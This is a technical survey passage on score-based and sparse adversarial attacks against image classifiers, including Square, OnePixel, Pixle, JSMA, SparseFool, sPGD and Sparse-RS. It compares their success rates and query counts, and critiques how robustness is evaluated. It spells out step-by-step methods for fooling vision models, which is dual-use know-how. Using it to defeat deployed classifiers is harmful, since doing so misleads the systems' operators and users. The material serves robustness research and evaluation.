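Grouping the pixels saves the most queries. The exact shape matters less, since rectangles of random proportions but the same average area need only 20 more queries than squares.

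The fastest version of Square lacks a mathematical guarantee that a slower one has. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, on a smooth function without limits on the image, random search with independent signs eventually reaches a point where the slopes are close to zero. The proof fails with one sign per channel, because if the slopes alternate between +1 and −1 like the colours of a chessboard, a 2 × 2 square of one sign has no effect. The slopes of real networks evidently don't follow this pattern, since the version with one sign per channel needs half as many queries.

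Square also works on networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between the pixels they read. It fooled three of these networks on every image, with averages of 48 to 86 queries. The filter argument doesn't apply to transformers, which split an image into patches and compare them. Zheng and colleagues found that most query attacks needed more queries or succeeded less often against the transformer ViT-B/16 than against ResNet-50. But ConvNeXt-T, which is convolutional, was also harder to attack, so the difference probably isn't due to filters alone. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to smoother boundaries between the classes.

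### How many queries Square needs

Wang compared Square with three attacks that estimate gradients, on 1,000 ImageNet images and three ordinary networks. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image, with an ε of 0.05. Each cell gives the failure rate and the average number of queries.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 13.2%; 1,763 | 8.7%; 1,335 | 6.5%; 918 |
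| ZO-signSGD | 10.6%; 927 | 7.8%; 887 | 2.2%; 687 |
| Bandits | 8.4%; 1,339 | 3.4%; 854 | 4.6%; 596 |
| Square | 0.5%; 217 | 0.0%; 78 | 0.0%; 31 |

Square failed least often and needed a small fraction of the queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues report almost identical results for Square in the same setting, with averages of 197, 73 and 31 queries. For Bandits, which improves on NES by reusing information from earlier steps, they corrected a mistake in how the published code selects images and report failure rates less than half of Wang's. Even so, Bandits needed 727 queries on average against ResNet-50. On VGG-16, Square's median was a single query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

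Square's whole attack on a typical image therefore takes far fewer queries than one step of SPSA, which takes 16,384 with Uesato and colleagues' settings. The comparison favors Square, because Square was allowed perturbations more than six times as large and SPSA's settings weren't meant to save queries. With an ε of 4/255, Square needed 652 queries on average against ResNet-50 and failed on 0.3% of images.

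Averages like these usually leave out failed attacks, which favours methods that fail on difficult images. With an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 5, Square needed an average of 1,100 queries against Inception-v3, while another attack, SimBA, needed 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square on 7.1%. On the images where Square, SimBA and Bandits all succeeded, Square averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

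Targeted attacks need many more queries than untargeted ones. Against Inception-v3 under ℓ∞, Square reached a randomly chosen class on every image, but took 4,584 queries on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues used cross-entropy instead of the margin for targeted attacks. They suspect that with 1,000 classes the target class's strongest competitor keeps changing, so later steps in a search guided by the margin partly undo earlier ones. Under ℓ2, the targeted version failed on 33.5% of images, more often than Bandits (24.5%) and SimBA (25.5%).

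Square is no longer the most efficient score-based attack. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, it was the best random-search attack, but MCG did better overall. MCG and the next-best attacks also need a suitable surrogate model to guide their queries, whereas Square needs only the target's scores. Sparse-RS later applied Square's kind of random search to attacks that change only a few pixels.

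### Where Square beat gradient attacks

Square has less information to work with than gradient attacks, but it has outperformed them on several models, mostly on MNIST or where the gradients were misleading.

On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the best published white-box attack had reduced accuracy to 93.33% at ε = 0.3. Square reduced it to 92.58%. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square reduced accuracy to 88.25%, slightly above the 88.13% reached by the best white-box attack. These results took up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image.

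The gap was far larger when Andriushchenko and colleagues used ℓ2 attacks on the same MNIST network, which had been trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. PGD does poorly there because of gradient masking. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack. Square and Bandits each had one run of at most 10,000 queries.

| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | Bandits | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
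| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

An evaluator who ran only PGD with one start would conclude that the network keeps most of its accuracy at a budget of 2.5, when it keeps almost none.

Restarts can sometimes make up for misleading gradients, but this can take many runs. Logit squeezing is a training method that penalises large logits. On an MNIST network trained this way, one run of PGD left 70.6% accuracy and 10,000 restarts left 5.0%, while a single run of Square left 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, PGD was stronger, leaving 1.7% after 100 restarts compared with 7.2% for Square.

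Square also broke a defence that averages the classifier's output over random points around the image. PGD had left it with a robust accuracy of 76.1% on ImageNet at 8/255, and Square reduced this to 0.4%.

Square can't replace gradient attacks. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 5,000 queries of Square leave 53.1% accuracy, while a targeted version of APGD leaves 44.3%. Zheng and colleagues found that some images resist every query attack they tried. These images tend to lie far from the boundary between classes, so a search without gradients must cover a long distance to reach it.

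### Why Square can succeed where SPSA fails

SPSA needs the margin to change in an informative way within a distance of δ, though it doesn't need the exact gradient. Suppose a defender rounds every value in the four-value example to the nearest 0.1 before classifying. Starting from the original image, where every value is 0.5, SPSA with δ = 0.01 queries points whose values are each 0.49 or 0.51. These all round back to 0.5, so every gradient estimate is zero and the attack doesn't move.

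Square makes much larger changes. With ε = 0.26, it tries values of 0.24 and 0.76, which round to 0.2 and 0.8. The four queries in the earlier table would return margins of 1.8, 0, 1.2 and −0.6, and the last one gives a wrong label. SPSA could also get past the rounding with a δ above 0.05 or a random starting point. But an attacker who can't look inside the model doesn't know which δ will work, and a large δ makes the slope estimates less accurate on models where a small one would work better.

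Square also keeps a change only if it lowers the margin. SPSA has no such check, so a step based on a misleading estimate can raise the margin and still be kept. The effects of neighbouring pixels add up in Square's uniform squares but largely cancel in SPSA's queries, because SPSA chooses a separate sign for every value.

The results for Bandits on the MNIST network fit this explanation. Bandits also estimates gradients, and at an ℓ2 budget of 2 it did no better than a single run of PGD.

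### Models on which both struggle

Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are two variants of adversarial training for CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, Gomes found that SPSA left 67% accuracy on the Feature Scatter network and 73% on the Adversarial Interpolation network, almost the same as PGD. AutoAttack left 39% on each. Square does somewhat better than SPSA but still misses many adversarial examples. With 5,000 queries on the full test set, it leaves 59.1% and 66.9% accuracy, while a gradient attack that targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn leaves about 37% on both.

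The success of that attack suggests one reason SPSA and Square fail. Both follow the margin, which depends only on the wrong class that currently has the highest score, and that class may not be the easiest to reach. An evaluator who took the agreement between SPSA and PGD as evidence against gradient masking would have overestimated the robustness of both networks by about 30 points.

A defender can also withhold the information that both attacks depend on. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a deliberately useless defence that rounds the output probabilities to exactly 0 or 1. SPSA then gets a difference of zero from almost every pair of queries. Square has nothing to guide it either, because no square appears to help until one changes the label. The defence also adds random noise to the image, which moves the decision boundary slightly between queries and stops label-only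 attacks that try to follow it. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker with access to the original logits could find them as easily as before. More recent defences, including those in *Random Logit Scaling*, *Dashed Line Defense* and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, disturb the scores in subtler ways.

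## Changing or moving a few pixels: OnePixel and Pixle

SPSA and Square can alter every value in an image, but only slightly. OnePixel and Pixle are also score-based attacks, but they change only a few pixels, by any amount.

### The pixel budget

Under a pixel budget k, the attacker can change at most k pixels, each to any colour. Each pixel counts once, so k = 1 allows the attacker to change all three of its colour values. JSMA counts each value separately, which makes the same k a stricter budget.

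The two ways of counting can favour different pixels. Suppose every value is 0.5 and the margin is linear, with weights of (3, −2, 1) on the three colour values of pixel A and (4, 0, 0) on those of pixel B. An attacker who may change one value should choose B, where setting the first value to 0 lowers the margin by 2, compared with at most 1.5 in A. An attacker who may change all three values of one pixel should choose A, where the margin can fall by 0.5 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 3, compared with 2 in B.

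Only the pixel range limits the size of each change. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) limits the number of pixels to make the change hard to notice. With a tight limit on size as well, changing a single pixel would have almost no effect. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 values, changing every value by 8/255 moved the output by 0.96, but the same change to one pixel moves it by less than 0.001. Even changing one pixel from mid-grey to an extreme colour moves the output by only 0.015. A one-pixel attack therefore needs an image close to the decision boundary or a pixel with far more influence than average.

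The changes are large in practice. Su and colleagues' attacks moved each colour value of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 158 brightness levels, depending on the network. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a variant that changes five pixels and tries to keep each change small, which needed about 19 levels per colour value. *GreedyPixel* (2025) assigns different threat models to sparse attacks with and without an ℓ∞ limit, and puts OnePixel among those without one.

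Such large changes also make gradients less useful. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error in the gradient's prediction for a full pixel change, and this bound grows with the curvature of the margin. A pixel with a large gradient at its current colour may therefore have little effect, or the opposite of the predicted effect, when its colour changes completely.

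### OnePixel: evolving a position and a colour

OnePixel uses differential evolution, a search method that Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997. It improves a whole population of candidate solutions at once and needs no gradients. Su and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. Create 400 candidates. Each consists of five numbers: a column, a row, and the red, green and blue values of the new colour. The starting positions are uniformly random, and the starting colours come from a bell curve centred on 128.
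2. For each candidate, pick three random members of the population, a, b and c, and create a child: a + 0.5(b − c).
3. Apply each child's change to the original image and query the model.
4. Compare each child with its own parent, the candidate in the same place in the list, and keep the better of the two.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 100 generations.

For example, let a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), b = (14, 8, 120, 60, 30) and c = (6, 10, 180, 20, 50). Half of b − c is (4, −1, −30, 20, −10), and adding this to a gives the child (14, 11, 170, 60, 80), which turns the pixel in column 14, row 11 dark red. The paper prints the formula with b + c, which is probably a misprint, since the standard method subtracts. With b + c, the red value in this example would be 350, above the maximum of 255.

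A child can replace only its own parent, so one good candidate doesn't quickly take over the population. As candidates gather around the same pixels and colours, the differences between them shrink, so the search takes smaller steps.

A candidate for k pixels has 5k numbers. If two of its positions coincide, it changes fewer than k pixels.

The score used to compare candidates depends on the attack's goal. For targeted attacks, Su and colleagues maximised the probability of the target class and, on the main test set, stopped early once it exceeded 50%. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, they minimised the probability of the true class and stopped once it fell below 5%.

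Each generation takes 400 queries, so one attack can use about 40,000. Attacks on the three CIFAR-10 networks averaged between 12,400 and 20,000 queries. A CIFAR-10 image allows about 17 billion one-pixel changes, which is too many to try. But trying only the eight extreme colours, in which every red, green and blue value is 0 or 255, at all 1,024 positions would take 8,192 queries. The best colour for attacking a neural network may not be an extreme one, but this search would have been a useful baseline.

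Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with a random search over one-pixel changes. Random search changed the label of 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of images on the three networks, while differential evolution changed 68.7%, 72.9% and 63.5%. It is unclear how fair this comparison was, because they report in one sentence that random search had 100 tries per image and in another that it had the same 80,000 evaluations as differential evolution.

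### Targeted and untargeted success

The three CIFAR-10 networks were AllConv (made only of convolutional layers), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. Su and colleagues attacked them on two sets of 32 × 32 images, the standard CIFAR-10 test set and a set from Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. The table gives the success rates when one pixel was changed.

| Images and goal | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
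|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, targeted | 19.8% | 23.2% | 17.1% |
| Kaggle, untargeted | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Standard, targeted | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| Standard, untargeted | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

The targeted rate is the share of attempts that produced the requested label. On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each of 500 images per network, one for each wrong class. They counted an image as an untargeted success if any of the nine worked, so an untargeted result could take up to 360,000 queries. If each attempt on AllConv had succeeded independently with probability 19.8%, about 86% of images would have had at least one success. The actual figure was 68.7%, so the successes were concentrated on certain images. For one picture of a dog, changing a single pixel was enough to get it classified as any of the other nine classes.

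People usually quote the Kaggle figures, but these overstate how easy the attack is. Many of the Kaggle images are blurred, rotated or clipped, or contain random bad pixels. Su and colleagues also attacked images that the networks had already mislabelled, taking the network's own prediction as the label to change. Changing a wrong label, perhaps even to the right one, doesn't produce an adversarial example in the usual sense. On the standard set they attacked only correctly classified images, as *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) does. The networks were also more accurate and more confident on this set, which Su and colleagues suggest is why the attack did worse there. They also cut the search for the targeted attacks to 300 candidates and 50 generations.

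The headline number also depends on the version of the paper. The current abstract gives 68.36%, the average of the three untargeted Kaggle results, while the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) quotes 70.97%.

The attack succeeded more often when it could change more pixels. On the Kaggle images, the targeted success rate was 40.6% with three pixels and 44.0% with five, and the untargeted rate was about 86% with either. The three-pixel attack was on AllConv, but the paper lists the five-pixel attack's network as AllConv in one place and NiN in another, so the effect of the last two pixels is uncertain.

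### Pixle: moving pixels that are already there

Pixle doesn't invent colours. It copies pixels from one part of the image to another. Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022), in *Pixle*, describe two versions of the search. The main one, called Restart-Iterative, works like this:

1. Choose a random rectangle of neighbouring pixels, called the source patch.
2. Use a mapping to assign each pixel in the patch a new position anywhere in the image.
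3. Copy each pixel's original colour to its new position. The pixels at the source stay as they are.
4. Query the model. If the probability of the true class is the lowest so far, remember this version of the image.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 a set number of times, always beginning with the current image. Then make the best version the current image.
6. Repeat the whole round until the label is wrong or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

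Pomponi and colleagues call each round a restart, but unlike a PGD restart, it continues from the best image found so far.

In the four-value classifier with w = (3, −2, 1, 0) and b = 0.2, each value can represent a grey pixel. The image (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) has a margin of 2.5. Copying the fourth pixel onto the first gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and a margin of 0.4. Pixle takes its colours from the original image, so it can still copy the first pixel's old value of 0.8 onto the second. This gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and a margin of −0.6, so the label is wrong after two pixel changes.

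Pixle cannot change an image whose pixels all have the same colour, as in the earlier version of this example, where all four values were 0.5. In that version, OnePixel could lower the margin from 1.2 to −0.3 by setting the first value to 0.

The second version of the search, called Iterative, adopts every improvement immediately. Pomponi and colleagues expected it to need fewer queries but to get stuck more often. When moving one pixel at a time on a CIFAR-10 network, Iterative succeeded on 94.3% of images with a limit of 10,000 iterations and used 697 queries on average. Restart-Iterative succeeded on 98.2% with 100 rounds and averaged 199 queries.

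Pixle can also swap the source and destination pixels instead of copying the source over the destination. A swap keeps all of the image's original colours but changes two pixels instead of one.

### Choosing where the pixels go

The simplest mapping sends each pixel to a random position, and Pomponi and colleagues used it in their main tests. They also tried four mappings that compare colours. "Similarity" sends a pixel to the position with the most similar colour, and "distance" to the one with the least similar. The two "distribution" versions choose the position at random, one with higher odds for more similar colours and the other with higher odds for more different ones. The table gives results for these four mappings on a VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10.

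| Mapping | Success rate | Average queries | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 17.6% | 8,297 | 40.1 |
| Similarity | 96.5% | 1,029 | 10.0 |
| Distance distribution | 99.3% | 536 | 5.9 |
| Similarity distribution | 99.1% | 605 | 3.1 |

The fixed distance mapping tries too few positions. In a mostly dark photograph with one white pixel, it sends nearly every dark pixel to the white pixel's position. Choosing at random avoids this. The similarity distribution needs the fewest pixels, perhaps because some of its moves replace a pixel with one of the same colour and change nothing.

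Random mapping with one-pixel patches on the same network needed fewer queries than any of these but changed more pixels than the two distribution versions. The paper gives 343 queries and 7.3 pixels in one table, and 199 queries and 10.2 pixels in another for what appears to be almost the same set-up. Differences between the mappings that are smaller than this gap may therefore mean little.

### Pixle against OnePixel

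Pomponi and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets. OnePixel could change five pixels and used 100 candidates for 50 generations. Pixle used 3 × 3 patches, with at most 100 rounds of 50 iterations.

| Images and network | OnePixel success | Pixle success | Pixle queries | Pixels changed by Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 64.7% | 100% | 119 | 26.8 |
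| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 84.5% | 100% | 80 | 20.1 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet50 | 21.0% | 99.6% | 310 | 59.0 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 31.9% | 100% | 87 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 47.7% | 98.0% | 341 | 155.7 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 31.9% | 99.0% | 519 | 98.5 |

Pixle beats OnePixel in every row, but it changes 4 to 31 times as many pixels. The query counts aren't comparable either. OnePixel averaged about 5,100 queries in every row, which is what 100 candidates use in 51 rounds. It apparently ran every round even on images where it had already succeeded, although the paper states that every attack stopped at its first success.

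Smaller patches make for a fairer comparison. The next table shows what happens to Pixle when the side of the patch changes.

| Patch | CIFAR-10, ResNet18: success; queries; pixels | ImageNet, ResNet50: success; queries; pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 100%; 314; 6.9 | 94.5%; 1,417; 28.9 |
| 3 × 3 | 100%; 119; 26.8 | 98.0%; 341; 155.7 |
| 5 × 5 | 100%; 78; 51.6 | 99.5%; 223; 286.2 |

On CIFAR-10, Pixle typically accepts about seven patches of one pixel, three of nine pixels, or two of 25. Larger patches need fewer queries but change many pixels unnecessarily. With single-pixel patches, Pixle fools the classifier on every CIFAR-10 image and changes 6.9 pixels on average, not far above the five that OnePixel could use. Pixle is therefore probably the better search, but only a test with the same k for both attacks could confirm this.

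Pixle also did better in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, succeeding for nearly every pair of original and target classes, while OnePixel failed for most.

### Counting the pixels that really changed

Pixle can change fewer pixels than it moves. Moving a pixel onto one of the same colour leaves the image unchanged, so it doesn't use any of the pixel budget but may waste a query. Such moves are common in plain images. In a two-colour image that is 80% black, a random copy has no effect 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two pixels from one patch can also land on the same position, in which case the second overwrites the first. If a 3 × 3 patch has two moves onto matching colours and two others that share a destination, its nine moves change six pixels.

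An evaluator should compare the final image with the original and count the positions where at least one colour value differs. If a pixel changes from (200, 40, 90) to (200, 60, 90), that counts as one changed pixel and one changed value.

A successful Pixle attack may also exceed the pixel budget. Pomponi and colleagues state the problem with a limit on the change, but neither version of their search checks it. With k = 20, a single 5 × 5 patch can exceed the budget, and an evaluator must then count the attack as a failure even if the classifier mislabels the image. The averages in the tables don't show how often this happens. In the CIFAR-10 test with 3 × 3 patches on ResNet18, the number of changed pixels had a mean of 26.8 and a standard deviation of 22.8, so some images needed far fewer than 20 and others far more.

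Pixle stays within a budget of k pixels if it copies 1 × 1 patches and runs for at most k rounds, because each round changes at most one more pixel. At 50 iterations per round, k = 20 would take up to 1,000 queries.

### OnePixel on a large image

The number of possible positions grows with image size, but the number of candidates usually doesn't. 400 random candidates land on about a third of the pixels in a 32 × 32 image, but fewer than 1% in a 227 × 227 image.

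Su and colleagues ran this test on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, using 150 images and the same search settings as before. Altering one pixel changed the label of 16.0% of the images, with a standard error of about three percentage points. The wrong label had an average probability of only 22.9%, because the search lowered the true class's probability without favouring any other class. They didn't run targeted attacks on ImageNet.

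Pomponi and colleagues conclude that OnePixel works well on small images and fails on larger ones. Their results only partly support this. When allowed to change five pixels, OnePixel succeeded more than twice as often against the ImageNet ResNet50 as against the TinyImageNet one, although ImageNet's images are larger. The networks and the number of classes also differ between the datasets, and either could matter more than image size. Both VGG16 results are 31.9%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

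A low success rate on a large image could mean that few one-pixel adversarial examples exist or that the search missed them. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) shows that the search can miss many. Concolic testing runs a program on a real input, records the conditions that the input meets, and then solves for an input that would meet different ones. The paper applied it to 500 combinations of model and image, using three transformers, a ResNet18 and a VGG16, and allowed one changed pixel and 900 seconds for each combination. Concolic testing succeeded on 300 combinations, and differential evolution succeeded on 75.

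Concolic testing found a one-pixel adversarial example in 236 (56%) of the 425 cases where differential evolution failed. More time would probably not have helped differential evolution much, since its success rate had levelled off before the time limit. But differential evolution succeeded in 11 cases that concolic testing missed.

### Why the success rates don't compare with PGD's

Torchattacks runs OnePixel, Pixle and PGD with the same kind of command, so an evaluator can easily put their success rates in one column. But PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 can change every value in the image by up to eight levels, while OnePixel with a budget of one pixel can change only that pixel, by any amount. A typical example from either attack therefore exceeds the other's budget.

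Two linear models show how much the results can differ. Both take 1,024 grey pixels, each with a value of 0.5, and have a margin of 0.4.

| Model | Largest drop in margin at ε = 8/255 | Largest drop with one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight is 0.02 | 0.64 (attack succeeds) | 0.01 (attack fails) |
| One weight is 1, the rest are 0 | 0.03 (attack fails) | 0.5 (attack succeeds) |

Which of the two models ranks higher depends on the threat model. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* likewise warns that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

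Converting the changes to a common measure doesn't solve the problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) ranks attacks on a bone-fracture classifier by the average change over the whole image. A pixel attack scored 0.00019 and FGSM 0.0175, and the review concludes that the pixel attack is particularly hard to detect. But the average includes the pixels that the attack didn't change. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing one pixel by 0.5 gives an average change of 0.0005, about 1/64 of the average when PGD changes every value by 8/255. Yet that one pixel changes about 16 times as much as any pixel in the PGD image, and may well be easier to see.

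Su and colleagues also compare their attack with FGSM, which fooled NiN on 93.7% of images by changing all 1,024 pixels, while OnePixel fooled it on 35.2%. They conclude that one pixel is enough for most natural images, but their own figures for the standard test set contradict this. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, likewise write that a single pixel "can reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". On the standard CIFAR-10 images, however, the untargeted attack failed about two-thirds of the time or more, and its wrong labels had an average probability of 54% to 60%. The review covers 32 studies and criticises the field for relying on toy datasets and inconsistent measures. It also finds that most one-pixel attacks still use differential evolution.

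OnePixel and Pixle can still reveal weaknesses that an ℓ∞ attack would miss. A successful OnePixel attack shows that changing a single pixel can change the predicted label, and it identifies the pixel and the colour. Su and colleagues also found that some misclassifications are much easier to cause than others. Changing one pixel often makes a classifier label a cat as a dog but hardly ever as a car, so the attack roughly shows which classes lie close together.

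When Pixle succeeds, it fools the network using only colours the image already contains, so a defence that looks for colours foreign to the image would miss the attack. However, Pixle's success rates of 98% to 100% were measured on networks with ordinary training and cannot be used to predict its success against a defended network.

Neither attack is a good choice for estimating robust accuracy under a pixel budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* mentions both as earlier work but leaves them out of its experiments, which compare stronger sparse attacks such as Sparse-RS and sparse PGD.

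## Finding the few pixels that matter: stronger sparse attacks

OnePixel and Pixle make little use of the information they gather about individual pixels, so they can miss adversarial examples that a better search would find. Stronger attacks under a pixel budget k either use the model's gradient to find promising pixels or use a more efficient random search. An attack published in November 2026 combines both approaches.

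### Why the right pixels are hard to choose

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so an attacker who may change 20 of them can choose the set in about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways, before picking any colours. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, point out that finding the smallest set that works is NP-hard in general, so practical attacks use approximations.

PGD works well with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets because they are convex. Any point between two permitted changes is also permitted, so the attack can move gradually from one to the other. A pixel budget is not convex. If two changes alter 20 pixels each and have none in common, the point halfway between them alters 40, which exceeds a 20-pixel budget.

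Projection can then undo the attack's progress. Suppose k = 1 and PGD has moved one pixel from 0.5 to 0. The gradient now favours a second pixel, and a small step moves it by 0.1. Projection keeps only the larger change, so it resets the second pixel to its original value, and this repeats at every later step.

The gradient can also mispredict the effect of a full pixel change. Suppose two grey pixels, A and B, each have a value of 0.2. Raising A by t changes the margin by −t + 2t², and raising B by t changes it by −0.3t. The table shows what happens when each pixel rises by 0.8, to its maximum.

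| Pixel | Slope of the margin | Predicted change in margin | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.80 | +0.48 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

An attacker who follows the slopes picks A and makes the image harder to misclassify. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error in the gradient's prediction by λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ is a limit on how quickly the pixel's slopes change. For pixel A, λ is 4 and C is 1, so the error could be as large as 2, and it is actually 1.28. The gradient would have to predict a drop of more than 2 to guarantee on its own that changing A helps.

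### JSMA, SparseFool, PGD₀ and σ-zero

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. At each step, JSMA computes how each class's output changes with each input value. It then considers pairs of values that together raise the target class's output and lower the total of the others, and picks the pair with the largest product of the two effects. It uses pairs because few single values meet both conditions. For example, one value might raise the target's output at a rate of 5 but also raise the others' total at 0.1, while a second lowers the target's output at 0.5 and the others' total at 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target's output at 4.5 and lower the others' total at 5.9.

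On MNIST, JSMA reached the chosen wrong digit 97% of the time and changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average. However, it searches over pairs of input values, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the image size, from about 307,000 on MNIST to 11 billion for a 224 × 224 colour image. Modas and colleagues left JSMA out of their ImageNet tests for this reason.

Their own attack, SparseFool, replaces the ℓ0 count with the ℓ1 norm, which also favours changing few values but is much easier to minimise. An ℓ1 version of DeepFool fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet image, but many of its pixels were outside the valid range, and clipping them cut the success rate to 13%. SparseFool instead finds a nearby point on the decision boundary with ordinary DeepFool, treats the boundary there as flat, and moves the value with the steepest slope. If that value reaches 0 or 1 before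 the image crosses this flat boundary, the attack goes on to the next steepest. In the earlier four-value example with b = 0.6, this moves the first value by 0.5 and the second by 0.05. Since real boundaries curve, SparseFool repeats the whole procedure until the label changes.

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) adapted PGD to change at most k pixels. Their PGD₀ takes an ordinary gradient step on all pixels, keeps the k pixels whose changes are largest within the valid range, and restores the rest. They also built CornerSearch, which needs only the classifier's scores. It first tries all eight extreme colours at every pixel, the baseline suggested earlier for OnePixel, which takes about 401,000 queries on a 224 × 224 image. It then combines changes at random, favouring those that did best alone.

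σ-zero, from Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, is a minimum-norm attack. It makes the number of changed values differentiable by approximating it with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), where σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09, so the attack can lower the count gradually. After each step it sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the classifier's label is wrong and falls while it is right; a higher threshold removes more changes. Cinà and colleagues count colour values rather than pixels, so σ-zero doesn't directly minimise the number of pixels.

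### Sparse PGD: separating positions from colours

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write the change as a product, δ = p · m. The first factor, p, contains a colour change for every pixel in the image. The second, m, is a mask that equals 1 at the k chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. Their attack, sPGD, works like this:

1. Start with random colour changes and a random score for every pixel.
2. Set the mask to 1 at the k pixels with the highest scores.
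3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + p · m.
4. Update the colours by the sign of the gradient, as PGD does under ℓ∞, but with only the valid pixel range as a limit.
5. Update the pixel scores along their own gradient and return to step 2.
6. If the mask hasn't changed for three steps and the label is still right, draw new random scores.

The mask in step 2 jumps from one set of pixels to another, so it has no useful gradient. sPGD leaves this jump out when it computes the gradient of the scores. Step 6 is there because small changes in the scores often leave the mask unchanged. If k = 1 and the two highest scores are 0.5 and 0.3, the mask stays the same until the second score overtakes the first.

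Step 4 has two versions. The projected version updates the colours of only the k chosen pixels. The unprojected version updates the colours of all pixels by the same step size, so any pixel that enters the mask later already has an adjusted colour. Zhong and Liu found that each version works better on some models and recommend running both.

They also used 20 steps of sPGD for adversarial training, in a plain version (sAT) and a version based on TRADES (sTRADES). The strength of the training attack matters a great deal. A network trained with TRADES against PGD₀ kept 61.1% accuracy against PGD₀ with k = 20, but only 4.5% under the strongest attacks that Zhong and Liu tried. sTRADES kept 61.7% under the same attacks.

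In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) show that weak sparse attacks fail mainly because they choose the wrong pixels. They trained a network against a single step of sPGD, then scaled that attack's changes by factors from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy never fell below 69.1%, although stronger attacks with the same pixel budget reduced it to zero. The scaling test doesn't rule out that the one-step attack chose bad colours, but the stronger attacks also changed largely different pixels.

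### Sparse-RS and the ensemble

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, use no gradients. Their attack is a random search like Square, adapted to a pixel budget:

1. Choose k pixels at random and set each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Restore some of these pixels, and change an equal number of new ones to random extreme colours.
3. Query the model. Keep the swap if the loss has improved, and undo it otherwise.
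4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

Sparse-RS always uses exactly its full budget. With a budget of k = 50 pixels, it left a VGG-16 network correct on 1.8% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 13.0% for PGD₀ and 57.4% for a version of JSMA, both of which had access to gradients. When the budget was 50 colour values instead of 50 pixels, the network remained correct on 7.2% under Sparse-RS. With k = 150 pixels, the attack fooled the same network on every image the network had originally classified correctly, using a median of 25 queries.

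Zhong and Liu found that sPGD beat Sparse-RS on CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ1 or ℓ2 robustness, while Sparse-RS did better on those trained for ℓ∞ or sparse robustness. They therefore combined the attacks in sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), an ensemble that runs unprojected sPGD, projected sPGD and Sparse-RS for up to 10,000 iterations each. Once one attack succeeds on an image, the others skip it. APGD's adaptive steps, momentum and DLR loss didn't help under a pixel budget, so sAA leaves them out.

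If one unit of compute is 10,000 forward passes and a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each sPGD run takes 3 units per image and Sparse-RS takes 1. If all three attacks fail on an image, they take 7 units in total.

### A proposal and an acceptance rule

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, published in November 2026, treats all these attacks as local searches. Each state is a set of changed pixels and their colours. At each step, the attack proposes a new state, then uses an acceptance rule to determine whether to move there. sPGD uses the gradient to propose states and accepts all of them, even those that make the attack worse. Sparse-RS proposes states at random but accepts only improvements.

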